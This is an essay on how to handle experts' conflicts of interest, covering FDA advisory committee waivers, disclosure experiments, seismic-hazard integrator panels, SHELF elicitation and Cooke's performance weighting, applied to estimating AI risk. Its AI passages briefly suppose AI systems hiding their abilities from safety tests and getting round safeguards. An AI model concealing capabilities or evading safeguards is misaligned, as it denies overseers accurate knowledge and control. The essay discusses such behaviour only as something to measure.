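The US Food and Drug Administration regularly has to choose between experts with a stake in the outcome and people who know less. It asks committees of outside experts questions such as whether to approve a new drug. Committee members vote in public, but the agency makes the final decision. Federal law generally bars members from meetings that could affect their own finances, but the agency can grant a waiver to someone whose expertise it needs.

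*Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007), a consultancy's study for the FDA, examined whether members with conflict-of-interest waivers knew more than the others. It covered 124 standing members, 32 of them with waivers, who attended 16 meetings. The researchers scored each member from 0 to 1 on years of experience, years of clinical practice, number of publications and h-index, which measures how often other researchers cite a person's work, and then averaged the four scores.

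Members with waivers had an average score of 0.40, compared with 0.31 for the others. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about three times in a thousand. An average member would have to publish another 260 papers to raise their score by that much. Members with larger financial interests didn't score higher than those with smaller ones. The median interest was worth $14,500.

The index measures how eminent someone is, which is only loosely related to whether they can judge a particular drug. The FDA also granted 85% of the waivers under a provision that requires the need for a member's services to outweigh the potential conflict. A less accomplished expert with the same investments would have been less likely to get a waiver, so the members with waivers may have scored well because the FDA had selected them for their expertise. The study therefore can't show that experts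 with conflicts know more in general.

Ackerley and colleagues also looked for people who could replace 17 of the members with waivers. In about 88 hours of searching citation databases and websites, they found 70 candidates with an average score of 0.54. FDA staff then searched the candidates' papers for declarations of interest. Thirty-two had disclosed financial conflicts, and 30 had stated that they had none. In theory, those 30 were enough to replace the 17 in every field except pharmacology.

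But when the staff ran the same search on the 17 members, all of whom were known to have conflicts, it found disclosed financial conflicts for only 11, and three had stated in print that they had none. If the search missed conflicts among the candidates at the same rate, about 20 of the 70 had no conflict. That correction isn't in the study and rests on only 17 people, but it suggests that replacing the members would have been difficult but not hopeless. Ackerley and colleagues called the possibility of a conflict-free panel "speculative" and expected such a panel to cost more and delay decisions. They didn't ask any of the candidates whether they would serve.

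Several public-interest groups disagreed. The Center for Science in the Public Interest reanalysed the data and concluded that they showed the opposite, according to Quality Digest's *FDA Could Find Independent Experts* (2007). FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007) reports that the groups told the agency's commissioner he could easily find qualified experts without conflicts. Both sides had a stake in this argument too. The FDA had granted the waivers, paid for the study and searched for conflicts, while the groups were pressing it to do without conflicted members.

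The answer may depend partly on how hard an agency looks for experts without a stake. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed FDA staff and former committee members, who generally agreed that the agency and the drug industry wanted the same leading experts. FDA officials also thought word of mouth was the best way to recruit, although it could produce only a limited number of names. Experts with industry ties probably know many others with such ties, so recruiting this way could make independent experts seem scarcer than they are.

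### Ties to one company and ties to several

Experts with conflicts of interest don't necessarily vote differently from those without. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, compared the financial interests and votes of 1,379 members of drug committees. The journal's publisher, the Milbank Memorial Fund (2016), says the data cover almost 16,000 votes from about 380 meetings over 15 years.

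Members whose only financial ties were to the company seeking approval tended to vote in its favour. Those with ties to both that company and its competitors showed no such bias. Someone paid by several companies may not depend much on any one of them, or the competing interests may cancel out. Or several companies may hire the same person for their good judgement. We can't tell from the votes which explanation is right, or whether the money caused the bias, since a company may have hired its consultants because they already liked its drug.

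The finding casts doubt on rules based only on the total amount of money a member has earned. A limit of $20,000 would exclude a member who earned $50,000 from five rival companies and admit one who earned $10,000 from the company whose drug was under review, though Pham-Kanter's results suggest that the second member is the greater concern.

Other research has found that conflicts rarely change a committee's decision. The consumer group Public Citizen analysed 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, the group found only a "weak relationship" between some types of conflict and voting, and excluding the conflicted members wouldn't have changed the outcomes. It still recommended excluding members with large conflicts. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes later research that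 also found little effect on outcomes. These results are compatible with Pham-Kanter's, because bias can affect members' votes without changing the result, as when two members of the majority are biased in a 12 to 3 vote.

### Limits on waivers

The year the 2007 study came out, Congress capped the number of waivers for experts with conflicts, and the cap tightened every year until 2012. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) cites two studies that found waivers became less common and linked the fall since late 2008 to the new law. Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform* reports that committee vacancies reached 24% in the 2012 fiscal year. Congress removed the cap in 2012, which Pink Sheet suggested might make seats easier to fill.

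Waivers remained rare without the cap, staying below 4% of meeting participants every year from 2015 to 2024. GAO counted 2,566 invitations to meetings of 17 drug committees between June 2018 and September 2024. These led to 123 recusals (cases where a possible conflict kept someone out of a meeting) and 51 waivers, 24 of them for members of the cancer-drug committee. So the FDA has filled most of its seats without waivers, though this has been harder for the cancer-drug committee.

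That is fairly good evidence that excluding experts with financial conflicts is workable in drug regulation, but the FDA relies on members to report their own interests and doesn't check other sources. In 2019 it withdrew its guidance on how it decides what counts as a financial conflict, and by March 2026 it hadn't published a replacement, so outsiders can't tell how strict the test is. None of the figures show whether the committees' advice became better or worse.

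The policy shifted again in April 2025, when the FDA announced that it would restrict employees of the companies it regulates from serving as official committee members. PharmTech reported that these employees could still present their views and that the agency would allow rare exceptions. But the industry representatives on these committees already had no vote.

In July 2026 an FDA committee considered whether pharmacies should be able to make seven peptides, short chains of amino acids popular with wellness influencers. BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility* (2026) counted seven committee members with ties to peptide businesses. AJMC's *FDA Panel Backs 6 Peptides for Compounding* (2026) reports that the committee narrowly backed six of the peptides, although FDA staff had recommended against all seven. PBS News noted that the agency had added several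 experts to the committee that week, including academics with no connection to the industry.

The staff may have been wrong about the peptides, and industry ties don't prove that anyone voted for financial gain. But a few biased members can decide a narrow vote, so the reassuring results from earlier meetings may not apply to a committee where this many members have a stake.

### Exclusion, disclosure and advice without a vote

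Excluding experts with a stake removes both their bias and their knowledge. In the invented example, the decision-maker is left with only the statistician's estimate, which has an error of 4, while the best mixture has an error of 1.33. The loss is smaller when the bias is large. If the bias is 3, for example, the best mixture has an error of 2.86. Exclusion therefore makes the most sense when the bias is probably large, or when outsiders know almost as much as insiders.

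Replacing experts who have a stake also works only if the replacements have none. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that some patient and consumer representatives on FDA committees have ties to groups that drug companies fund, even though these representatives might seem a good counterweight to industry. Both authors add that the FDA has paid less attention to these ties than to those of the committees' scientific members.

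Disclosure is a milder rule, because the expert declares the stake but stays on the panel. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. The idea is that people who know about the conflict will treat the advice with suitable caution.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found two problems with disclosing conflicts of interest. People who learned about an adviser's conflict didn't discount the advice enough, and disclosure could make the advice itself more biased. Some advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected. Disclosure also gave them what psychologists call a *moral licence*, meaning they felt freer to exaggerate because they had given fair warning.

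*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, tested both mechanisms in experiments where advisers helped other people estimate house prices. Advisers inflated their recommendations much more when the other person knew about their conflict of interest. The people receiving the advice didn't discount it enough, even though they knew it was biased. Other research suggests that disclosure can pressure people to follow advice they trust less, perhaps because rejecting it would look like an accusation.

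In the invented example, suppose disclosure leads the researcher to exaggerate more, so that her bias grows from 1 to 2. If the listener reduces the researcher's weight from 67% to 60%, the listener's expected error rises from 1.33 to 2.44. Even with the ideal weight of 44%, the error is 2.22. Disclosure helps the listener only if it adds more information than the extra exaggeration removes, for example by showing how large the bias is.

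Disclosure has done better in some other experiments. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review the argument that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce disclosure's harmful effects in the real world, since an adviser who expects to meet the same client again, for instance, has a reason to be careful. They reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Deck and Tracy (2020), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also report harmful effects in an experiment where advisers had reputations to protect.

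Cain helped write the original studies, so he has a position to defend, but the reply seems persuasive when applied to risk experts. Many of them probably believe what they say, and a listener who sees that an expert is sincere may decide that the stake doesn't matter. A regulator with trained staff might do better than the people in these experiments, though it would still have to guess how much to discount each expert's estimate. The 2011 paper still supports transparency, provided that nobody treats it as a substitute for removing the conflict.

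A decision-maker can also consult experts with a stake but let other people decide, as the FDA has done in several ways. The FDA could grant a limited waiver, which let an advisory committee member join the discussion but not vote. It can also invite guest speakers with conflicts, without a formal waiver, if they acknowledge their interests at the meeting. A draft FDA policy would have barred every member with a financial conflict from voting, but the final version dropped that provision, as Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Policy Allows Members With Financial Conflicts To Vote* reports.

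An expert who can't vote can still influence the decision by persuading the people who do. Companies evidently think speaking is worthwhile. The studies GAO reviewed found that drug companies seeking approval supported some members of the public who spoke at committee meetings, often by paying for travel and lodging.

Consultation helps if the information voters gain reduces their error more than the bias they pick up increases it. Suppose that listening to the researcher halves the variance of the statistician's errors, from 4 to 2, but also passes on half of the researcher's bias. If that bias is 1, the statistician's expected squared error falls from 4 to 2.25. If it is 2, the error is 3, which is still lower than either of them would manage alone. If it is 3, the error is 4.25, slightly worse than if the statistician hadn't listened. Nobody appears to have compared exclusion, disclosure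 and consultation on the same set of decisions, so choosing among them depends on this kind of reasoning and on separate evidence about each.

### What carries over to AI risk

Excluding experts with a stake would probably lose more information in AI than in drug regulation. A company that wants approval for a drug has to submit its trial results, so a committee member with no industry ties can study much of the same evidence as the company's own scientists. Staff at AI companies may know about unreleased systems, internal tests and failed safeguards that outsiders may never learn about. Part of the statistician's error comes from this missing evidence, and studying published papers won't correct that part.

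Replacements would also be harder to find in AI than in medicine. Ackerley and colleagues found 70 candidates in about two working weeks because medicine has so many well-published specialists. Far fewer people know both AI and the relevant dangers, and removing everyone with a stake might not leave enough of them for a committee.

Pham-Kanter's finding about multiple ties may apply only to some decisions. Approving a drug helps one company and may hurt its competitors, so a consultant to all of them has interests on both sides. The same could be true of a consultant to several AI companies who judges whether one of them should release a new system. But a rule that slowed down every developer would give all of that consultant's AI clients the same reason to object. The FDA could also learn from thousands of votes which ties mattered, and no body that estimates AI risk has a comparable record.

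Disclosure takes little effort, and the UN's scientific panel on AI requires it of its members. A minister who learns that a researcher owns $3 million in shares has reason to suspect that the researcher's estimate is too low, but still doesn't know whether to double the odds or multiply them by twenty. Disclosure is useful for choosing which claims to check, but the experiments give little reason to think it can replace checking them.

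Consulting insiders without giving them a vote therefore looks like the best starting point for AI, since it keeps their evidence and leaves the final judgement to a panel with less to gain. The panel members need to know enough to question what they hear, and they should hear from the company's critics as well as its staff. They could also write down their estimates before and after each session. If a session with company researchers moved the panel's median from 10% to 2%, everyone could see how much influence the researchers had and ask which evidence justified the change.

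The panel would still depend on the researchers to describe the evidence. If they reported three reassuring tests and left out a worrying fourth, the panel could become more confident but less accurate.

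## Can an appointed integrator do the work of a neutral expert?

Since the 1990s, engineers who assess earthquake risk at nuclear plants have had a procedure for panels like this. They divide a neutral expert's work into several roles instead of searching for such an expert. People from the field fill those roles, and an appointed integrator is responsible for the result.

They adopted this approach after two organisations disagreed about how often strong shaking would strike nuclear plants in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. In the mid-1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute made separate estimates, Livermore for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, and the Institute for the electricity industry. The National Research Council's *Introduction* to a later review recounts that both studies ranked the plants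 in roughly the same order of danger. But Livermore's average estimates were consistently higher, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

Livermore first found technical reasons why the industry's study had estimated a smaller danger than its own, although the industry's stake was another obvious possible explanation. The teams had used different models of ground shaking and different minimum sizes of earthquake, and only Livermore had corrected for local ground conditions. These differences explained the results, but not why competent people with similar data had chosen such different inputs. Researchers at Livermore later traced the problem to how each team had obtained its experts' judgements. Allowing for this reduced the gap between the estimates to small factors.

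The commission, the industry's institute and the US Department of Energy then sponsored a seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better procedure. Its report, *Recommendations for probabilistic seismic hazard analysis* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1997), concluded that differences between studies were "procedural rather than technical". If better questioning can close most of a gap between studies, the experts' stakes probably didn't cause most of it, though the two teams could still have shared a bias.

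In *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998) list the faults they found in earlier studies as members of the committee. Responsibility for the combined result was too diffuse, and the experts spent too little time face to face. Sponsors imposed rigid formulas in advance, and experts had to defend their own theories while judging everyone else's.

### Who does what

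A probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, or PSHA, calculates the chance that shaking at a site will exceed a given strength in a given period. It requires estimates of where and how often earthquakes of each size will happen, and how hard each would shake the site. Experts' models differ even on simple questions, such as how hard the ground shakes 10 kilometres from a magnitude 6.5 earthquake. *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009) explains each participant's role in settling such questions.

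*Resource experts* supply data, such as recordings of past earthquakes. *Proponents* each present and argue for one model, usually their own. The integrator chooses proponents to cover every credible model, and occasionally has to include a model that few specialists believe but that is too well known to ignore. Bias does less harm in proponents than in the other roles, since everyone expects a proponent to take a side.

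*Evaluators* question the proponents and decide how much weight each model deserves. An evaluator may have built one of the models herself, but she has to stop defending it and judge it by the same standard as the others. For example, she might give her own model 40% of the weight and two rivals 35% and 25%. Her estimate of the shaking would then be a probability distribution covering all three models' predictions.

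The *integrator* combines the evaluators' distributions and is responsible for the result. Budnitz and colleagues expect the job to take two or three people, because one person rarely knows the earth science, the hazard calculation and how to question experts. Integrators come from the same field as the other experts, because those experts have to accept them as peers. Their main task is to run the discussions so well that every evaluator ends up equally informed and deserves equal weight. They don't act as "super-experts" with the final say on whose theory is best.

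A *review panel* attends the workshops and comments while the team can still correct its mistakes. It asks whether the integrator has left out any serious model and whether the discussion was thorough. Its members must give their own views and not their employers'.

One person can change roles during a study. The integrator may ask an evaluator to act briefly as a proponent and explain a model she knows well, then return to evaluating. Later, each evaluator also acts as an integrator and estimates what the wider field would conclude. Everyone needs to know at each moment whether an expert is arguing or judging. A science court, where advocates argue before separate judges, would separate the roles more strictly, but the judges might lack firsthand knowledge of the models.

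In a full study, the evaluators begin with a shared database and then hear the proponents. Each evaluator then presents provisional distributions, which the others challenge. The specialists who calculate the hazard show each evaluator which of her choices substantially affect the result, and she can revise them. Budnitz and colleagues also recommend "active listening", in which people who disagree with an argument have to explain it back to the person who made it.

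### Whose view the result represents

The integrator aims to represent what the field thinks, which may differ from the true hazard. Budnitz and colleagues distinguish four kinds of consensus. Experts might all accept the same model or value, or all hold the same probability distribution. They might agree only that a distribution represents the panel as a group, or that it represents the whole scientific community. The committee chose the last kind, because experts who disagree about earthquakes can often agree on the range of opinion among their colleagues.

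The committee describes the target as the "center, body, and range" of views in the informed technical community. Roughly, these are the median view, the shape of the distribution around it, and the limits of what is credible. "Informed" means having seen the study's data and taken part in its discussions. Almost nobody outside the panel has done either, so the community is hypothetical, and a survey of the field couldn't measure its views.

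This target gives the integrator a way to handle outlying views. One earlier study included an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity would strike throughout the north-eastern United States. On a panel of five with equal weights, he would get a fifth of the total weight. But the integrator can ask the panel, including him, how many other specialists would support him. If they agree that one specialist in a hundred holds his view, Budnitz and colleagues allow the integrator to give it a weight of one in a hundred. If the other four experts each put the probability at 0.1%, this would lower the combined estimate from 20% to 1.1%.

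The integrator can remove an expert in carefully controlled circumstances. Budnitz and colleagues call someone an outlier only if his interpretation is far from everyone else's and he can't support it with data or reasoning that the others find solid. This protects a study from cranks, but it also lets experts who share a bias discount the one person who doesn't.

The discussions make the evaluators less independent by design. Equal weights make sense if experts are fully independent or about equally dependent on one another. Specialists in one field are never fully independent, so the committee tried to give them all the same evidence and arguments. This should remove errors caused by ignorance, but it makes agreement at the end of the workshops weaker evidence than agreement among people who have never met.

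### Four levels of study

The committee defined four levels of study, all with the same target.

| Level | Who judges the models | How they learn about them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An integrator, usually one person | Published papers and data | Conventional buildings |
| 2 | An integrator or small team | Also contacts proponents and owners of data | Toll bridges around San Francisco Bay |
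| 3 | One team of integrators | Also questions proponents at workshops | Models of shaking in the eastern US (2004) |
| 4 | Several evaluators or teams, with a separate integrator to combine their results | Workshops and individual interviews | Yucca Mountain in Nevada; Swiss nuclear plants |

The choice between a Level 3 and a Level 4 study depends on the budget, how controversial the question is and what the regulator will accept. A Level 3 study has only one team, so nobody can tell whether a different team would have reached a different answer. A Level 4 study gives some indication, because several evaluators each estimate the community's view.

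The 1997 guidance was mostly about Level 4 studies, and in 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission added practical advice on Levels 3 and 4. Its *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* became the guidance for new studies in 2018. They say what Level 1 and 2 studies must include, strengthen the framework for Level 3, and set out a more rigorous way to decide when an old study needs updating. They also describe the target as the range of "technically defensible interpretations", whereas the committee had written about a community's views. The new wording reduces the need to guess what absent colleagues would think, but someone still has to decide which interpretations are defensible.

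### Experience from real studies

Yucca Mountain, where the US government planned to bury nuclear waste, was an early test. Over four years, six teams of three experts assessed the likely earthquakes, and seven individual experts assessed the shaking they would cause. They could draw on 15 years of research at the site. For a separate study of volcanoes, the organisers chose ten experts from 70 candidates. When new magnetic surveys showed signs of buried volcanoes, eight experts made entirely new assessments, which took another four years, including a year's pause for drilling.

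The Swiss nuclear regulator required plant owners to carry out a Level 4 study. All the evaluators were from European countries, but the integrators came from the United States because nobody in Europe had equivalent experience. The procedure has since spread to Canada, South Africa, Spain and Japan, so regulators and plant owners evidently find it useful.

It is harder to tell whether the answers are right. Hanks and colleagues think the procedure gives the best results available, but they concede that there is no measure of whether a study has captured the community's views. The only real check would be to repeat a whole study with different experts and perhaps different integrators, and by 2009 nobody had done that.

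The results can also look implausible at very low probabilities. When analysts extended the Yucca Mountain study to shaking with a one-in-100-million chance per year, the predicted ground motions became extremely large. The seven experts, though well prepared, had apparently given some probability to shaking that may be physically impossible. Researchers then began a five-year programme on extreme shaking, including the physical limits on ground motion.

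A National Research Council panel reviewed the committee's work and liked the idea of an integrator. But in its *Summary and Conclusions*, the panel expected the cost to limit the full procedure to major critical facilities. It thought the recommended statistics were sometimes more sophisticated than the data warranted. It doubted that experts can assess the whole community's view on every relevant issue, which is an objection to the procedure's goal. The panel also complained that the committee hadn't documented in enough detail how it drew its lessons from earlier studies.

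The panel thought the committee's most important message was that careful choice of experts and skilful facilitation improve a study. It also suggested that combining opinions by judgement might be at least as valid as using a formula. Both points make the result depend heavily on the integrator, and Hanks and colleagues report that very few people are qualified for the job. In research on ground shaking, they count only five or six acknowledged leaders in the United States, who had appeared in one major study after another for 20 years or more. A blind spot that these people share could affect every study, and a review panel from the same field might not notice it.

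The procedure doesn't solve the problem of who appoints the integrator either. The sponsor hires the project leader, who selects the integrator, who selects the proponents and evaluators. In Switzerland the sponsors were the owners of the nuclear plants, who had an obvious interest in a low estimate. The regulator and the review panel can object, but only after someone else has assembled the team.

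Much of the evidence about the procedure also comes from people with a stake in its reputation. David Boore and Kevin Coppersmith served on the original committee and helped write the 2009 review, and Coppersmith also helped write the 2018 guidance. They and their colleagues are frank about the procedure's weaknesses, but their accounts are not an independent test of it.

### The rational impartial observer

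The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, is much cheaper and can take a single day. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan (2019) recommends about four to eight experts. The organisers record any conflicts of interest and collect the evidence in a dossier. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, then a median and quartiles. A facilitator reveals the answers and leads a discussion of why they differ, and the group then has to settle on one distribution.

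The experts may never share the same beliefs, so the facilitator asks them to agree on what an imaginary neutral expert, the *rational impartial observer*, would believe after hearing the whole discussion and seeing all the evidence. Suppose one doctor thinks a new test will detect 90% of cases and another thinks 60%. Even if neither changes her mind, both might accept that an impartial observer would expect something near 75%, with a good deal of uncertainty.

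The seismic committee asked experts about a community, while SHELF asks them about an ideal person. This is an advantage because an ideal person needn't share the community's prejudices. But the experts have to imagine this person using their own sense of what is reasonable, so a sincerely biased expert will expect any impartial observer to agree with her.

The facilitator can help by making experts explain their reasons and by stopping forceful or like-minded people from taking over. SHELF's developers claim on their website that an untrained facilitator should be able to do this competently by following the documents. But O'Hagan, one of the developers, also writes that the facilitator's expertise is as important as the experts'. The second view seems safer when everybody in the room has a stake.

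O'Hagan advises against inviting people whose opinions are too firmly held and suggests asking them to submit their judgements in writing instead, which makes them something like proponents. SHELF's written record lists the participants but not who made which argument. This anonymity may encourage candour, but it also prevents readers from learning whether the most reassuring argument came from someone who would profit from it.

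*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* describes a small test with three specialists in motor neurone disease. They were helping to plan a trial of a new diagnostic test, and two of them had helped write its grant application. Working alone and then as a group, they answered ten questions whose answers the researchers knew. The group's answers were more accurate than an equally weighted average of their individual answers on all three measures. They also beat Cooke's method, which weights experts by their performance on test questions, on two of the three.

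This is weak evidence because there were only three experts and ten questions, and the group had the advantage of seeing the questions before. Its distributions were also narrower, which could mean more knowledge or more overconfidence. The bigger limitation for the problem of stakes is that the questions were about existing facts, such as how common the disease is. Exaggerating those would have done little to promote the new test, so we can't tell from the experiment whether imagining an impartial observer restrains people who have something to promote.

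### Do these roles restrain advocacy?

Nobody appears to have measured how well either the evaluator's role or the imaginary observer restrains advocacy. O'Hagan explains that even a fair comparison of the methods' accuracy would require randomly assigning many genuine experts to different methods and having them answer many questions with known answers. Researchers have generally considered such a study impractical.

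Hanks and colleagues report from running the studies that experts who had made their names by proving everyone else wrong did well as proponents but often failed as evaluators. But they also report that experts in completed studies didn't give in to a single point of view without very good reason. Both impressions are plausible, but an organiser watching a workshop would struggle to tell an impartial evaluator from an advocate who had learned to sound impartial.

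The closest experimental evidence on imagining a neutral observer is discouraging. Spamann asked law students to stop being advocates and answer as a neutral observer, and the request had no detectable effect. But evaluators in a seismic study also have to explain rival arguments and defend their weights in front of people who know the subject. Babcock and colleagues reduced bias with a similar task, in which students had to list the weaknesses in their own case. If the evaluator's role works, it is probably because evaluators have to do this explaining and defending.

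The seismic studies could have collected some evidence on this by recording how evaluators' estimates changed. Hanks and colleagues advise against documenting provisional estimates, because experts who have to justify every change may become reluctant to change their minds. That concern is reasonable, but without such a record, nobody can tell whether a persuasive proponent changed the panel's estimates.

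### What AI risk lacks

Seismic evaluators all work from the same database. Doing the same for AI would require companies to hand over unreleased results, and a government might need legal powers to obtain them.

Seismologists also agree on how to calculate a hazard estimate, even when they argue about the inputs. They have used a standard method since the engineer Allin Cornell set it out in 1968, which is why specialists can tell an evaluator that a fierce dispute hardly affects the answer. AI experts disagree about the calculation as well as the inputs. Someone who thinks that people could lose control gradually, without any one system escaping, would reject Baum and colleagues' fault tree rather than adjust its probabilities. Seismologists can also compare the rates their models predict with recorded earthquakes, and nobody can do that for AI catastrophes.

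The informed community is also harder to define. With equal weights, the five experts' risk estimates of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90% have an arithmetic mean of 23%. If the integrator decided that only one specialist in a hundred would support the 90% estimate, gave it a weight of 1% and split the rest equally among the other four, the mean would fall to 7.4%. But that estimate might well have more support among safety researchers than among everyone who publishes on machine learning, so the result depends on whom the integrator includes. Hanks and colleagues define a credible model as one that researchers in the field have published, cited and used, but this doesn't help when people disagree about which field is relevant.

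A seismic study also has a client who can use a range. The study produces curves showing how likely each strength of shaking is and how uncertain that likelihood is, and engineers can build in a larger safety margin where the uncertainty is large. A minister deciding whether to pass a rule may find "between 0.1% and 90%" useless. If she asks for the mean instead, the figure depends mostly on how much weight the integrator gave to the highest estimates.

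Level 4 studies have also been slow, taking three or four years. By the end, an AI study would be describing systems that companies had already replaced. Hanks and colleagues suggest preparing the data beforehand and holding the workshops closer together, which could save some time.

An integrator would have a better chance with a narrower question, such as how often a particular safety test misses an AI system that is hiding its abilities. Researchers could build systems with known hidden abilities, share the results with every evaluator, and check their estimates within months. The people who designed rival tests could argue for them as proponents, and some might also make good evaluators.

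## Can a record of accurate forecasts replace neutrality?

A good forecasting record might matter more than impartiality. Researchers could check within months how well evaluators had estimated a safety test's failure rate. If an expert's forecasts kept proving accurate, a decision-maker might trust her without asking about her financial or personal ties, since a serious bias should have shown up as errors. But it would have shown up only if her stake gave her a reason to favor a particular answer on those earlier questions.

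### How Cooke's model weights experts

The best-known way to turn accuracy into weights is Cooke's classical model, which the SHELF group narrowly beat in the test with three specialists in motor neurone disease. The organisers ask each expert two kinds of question (Colson and Cooke, 2017, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*). The questions of interest are the ones the decision-maker needs answered. The *calibration questions* come from the same field, and the experts don't know the answers but the organisers do, or soon will. Recent studies used between 7 and 17 calibration questions.

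For each question, an expert typically gives a low value, a median and a high value. She should think there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the low value and a 5% chance that it lies above the high one. Her three values create four ranges, and over many questions the truth should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The *calibration score* is the probability that an expert whose ranges were exactly right would get results at least this far off by bad luck. To find it, the analyst calculates

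2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*),

where *N* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of true answers that fell in a range, *p* is the share that should have, and the sum covers all four ranges. The analyst then looks the result up in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

An expert could do well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the *information score* rewards narrow ones. It compares her ranges with an even spread over all the answers that anyone on the panel finds plausible. Her weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst picks the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score.

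Three invented experts each answered ten calibration questions. The second column counts how many true answers fell in each range, from lowest to highest.

| Expert | True answers in each range | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 59% |
| B | 0, 3, 5, 2 | 0.24 | 1.2 | 0.29 | 41% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0% |

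Expert C gave very precise answers, but the truth fell outside her outer limits six times when it should have done so about once. Any cut-off between 0.002 and 0.24 excludes her. Suppose the three experts then put the chance of an accident at 10%, 4% and 1% respectively. Equal weights give a combined estimate of 5%, and Cooke's weights give 7.5%.

Precision can't make up for poor calibration because calibration scores vary much more than information scores, which measure precision. In 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in these studies were statistically accurate, which is a good reason not to trust experts on their professional titles alone.

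### Does weighting by accuracy work?

Analysts seldom learn the true answers to the questions of interest, so they have to test the model on the calibration questions. When they used the same questions to set and test the weights, Cooke's performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. This test favors performance weights because they were chosen to fit those answers. Cross-validation is fairer because the analyst sets the weights using some of the questions and tests them on the rest. When Colson and Cooke used 80% of the questions to set the weights, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two kinds of weights were equally good, a result that lopsided would happen about once in a thousand times.

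The gain came entirely from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, the performance-weighted panel had about twice the information score of the equally weighted one, but only about three-quarters of its calibration score. Colson and Cooke consider this a small loss, given how widely calibration scores vary. The result is less reassuring for a decision-maker who worries mainly about bias, because the method wins on precision while being slightly less reliable. However, an earlier analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of comparisons.

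Other researchers have found less benefit. Robert Clemen, who first asked how the model does on new questions, left out one question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage when they analyzed 28 studies, but no significant difference when they later analyzed 40.

Cooke replies that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to his method, and he illustrates this with a coin. One expert says it has an 80% chance of landing heads and the other says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two get equal weight and the panel correctly says 50%. If the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the panel gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Leaving out one of the heads has the reverse effect, so the panel looks worse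 than it is every time. The objection seems sound, and it probably applies to some extent whenever an analyst holds questions back, so 26 out of 33 may understate the benefit.

Cooke invented the model, so he has a stake in the dispute over how to validate it, just as experts have a stake in the disputes it is meant to settle. He and Colson also chose the 80% split. At other splits, performance weights did better in 19 to 26 of the 33 studies, so the choice affects how strong the evidence is but not which method it favours.

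### Accurate on the test, biased on the question

The classical model has a more basic weakness when experts have a stake. The organisers can only test experts on questions whose answers will soon be known, and an expert may have nothing to gain by getting those wrong. The forensic experts Murrie studied could probably have scored practice files accurately for a researcher with no side in the case, but that accuracy would not have shown how their scores would shift once a prosecutor was paying them.

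A good forecasting record can make an expert's bias more damaging. Suppose experts A and B both believe that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%. B says 10%, but A says 1% because she owns shares in an AI company. With equal weights, the panel's estimate is 5.5%. With the weights in the table, A's better test results give her more influence, and the estimate falls to 4.7%.

Organisers could choose calibration questions that touch on experts' stakes, such as how many times A's employer will report this year that a model got round its safeguards. These questions would catch sincere bias more easily than deliberate lying. If motivated reasoning has made A too optimistic about her employer, she will probably do badly. But an expert who is lying on purpose would answer the calibration questions honestly to earn a high weight, then lie only about the risk that the policy depends on.

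Tests also provide little evidence about the accuracy of very small probabilities. If events that an expert calls one-in-a-thousand really happen one time in a hundred, there is still a 5% chance that none of 300 such events will happen. No panel answers 300 such questions, and many estimates of AI catastrophe are in this range.

### Superforecasters and the tournament of 2022

An appointer could instead look for accurate forecasters who don't work on AI. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project won a five-year forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, partly by picking out the participants with the best records. These *superforecasters* are generalists, and most have no career in AI to protect. They are similar to the invented statistician but have a much better forecasting record.

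From June to October 2022, Tetlock and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters and specialists together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters, answered questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and had incentives both to be accurate and to give reasons that made others more accurate.

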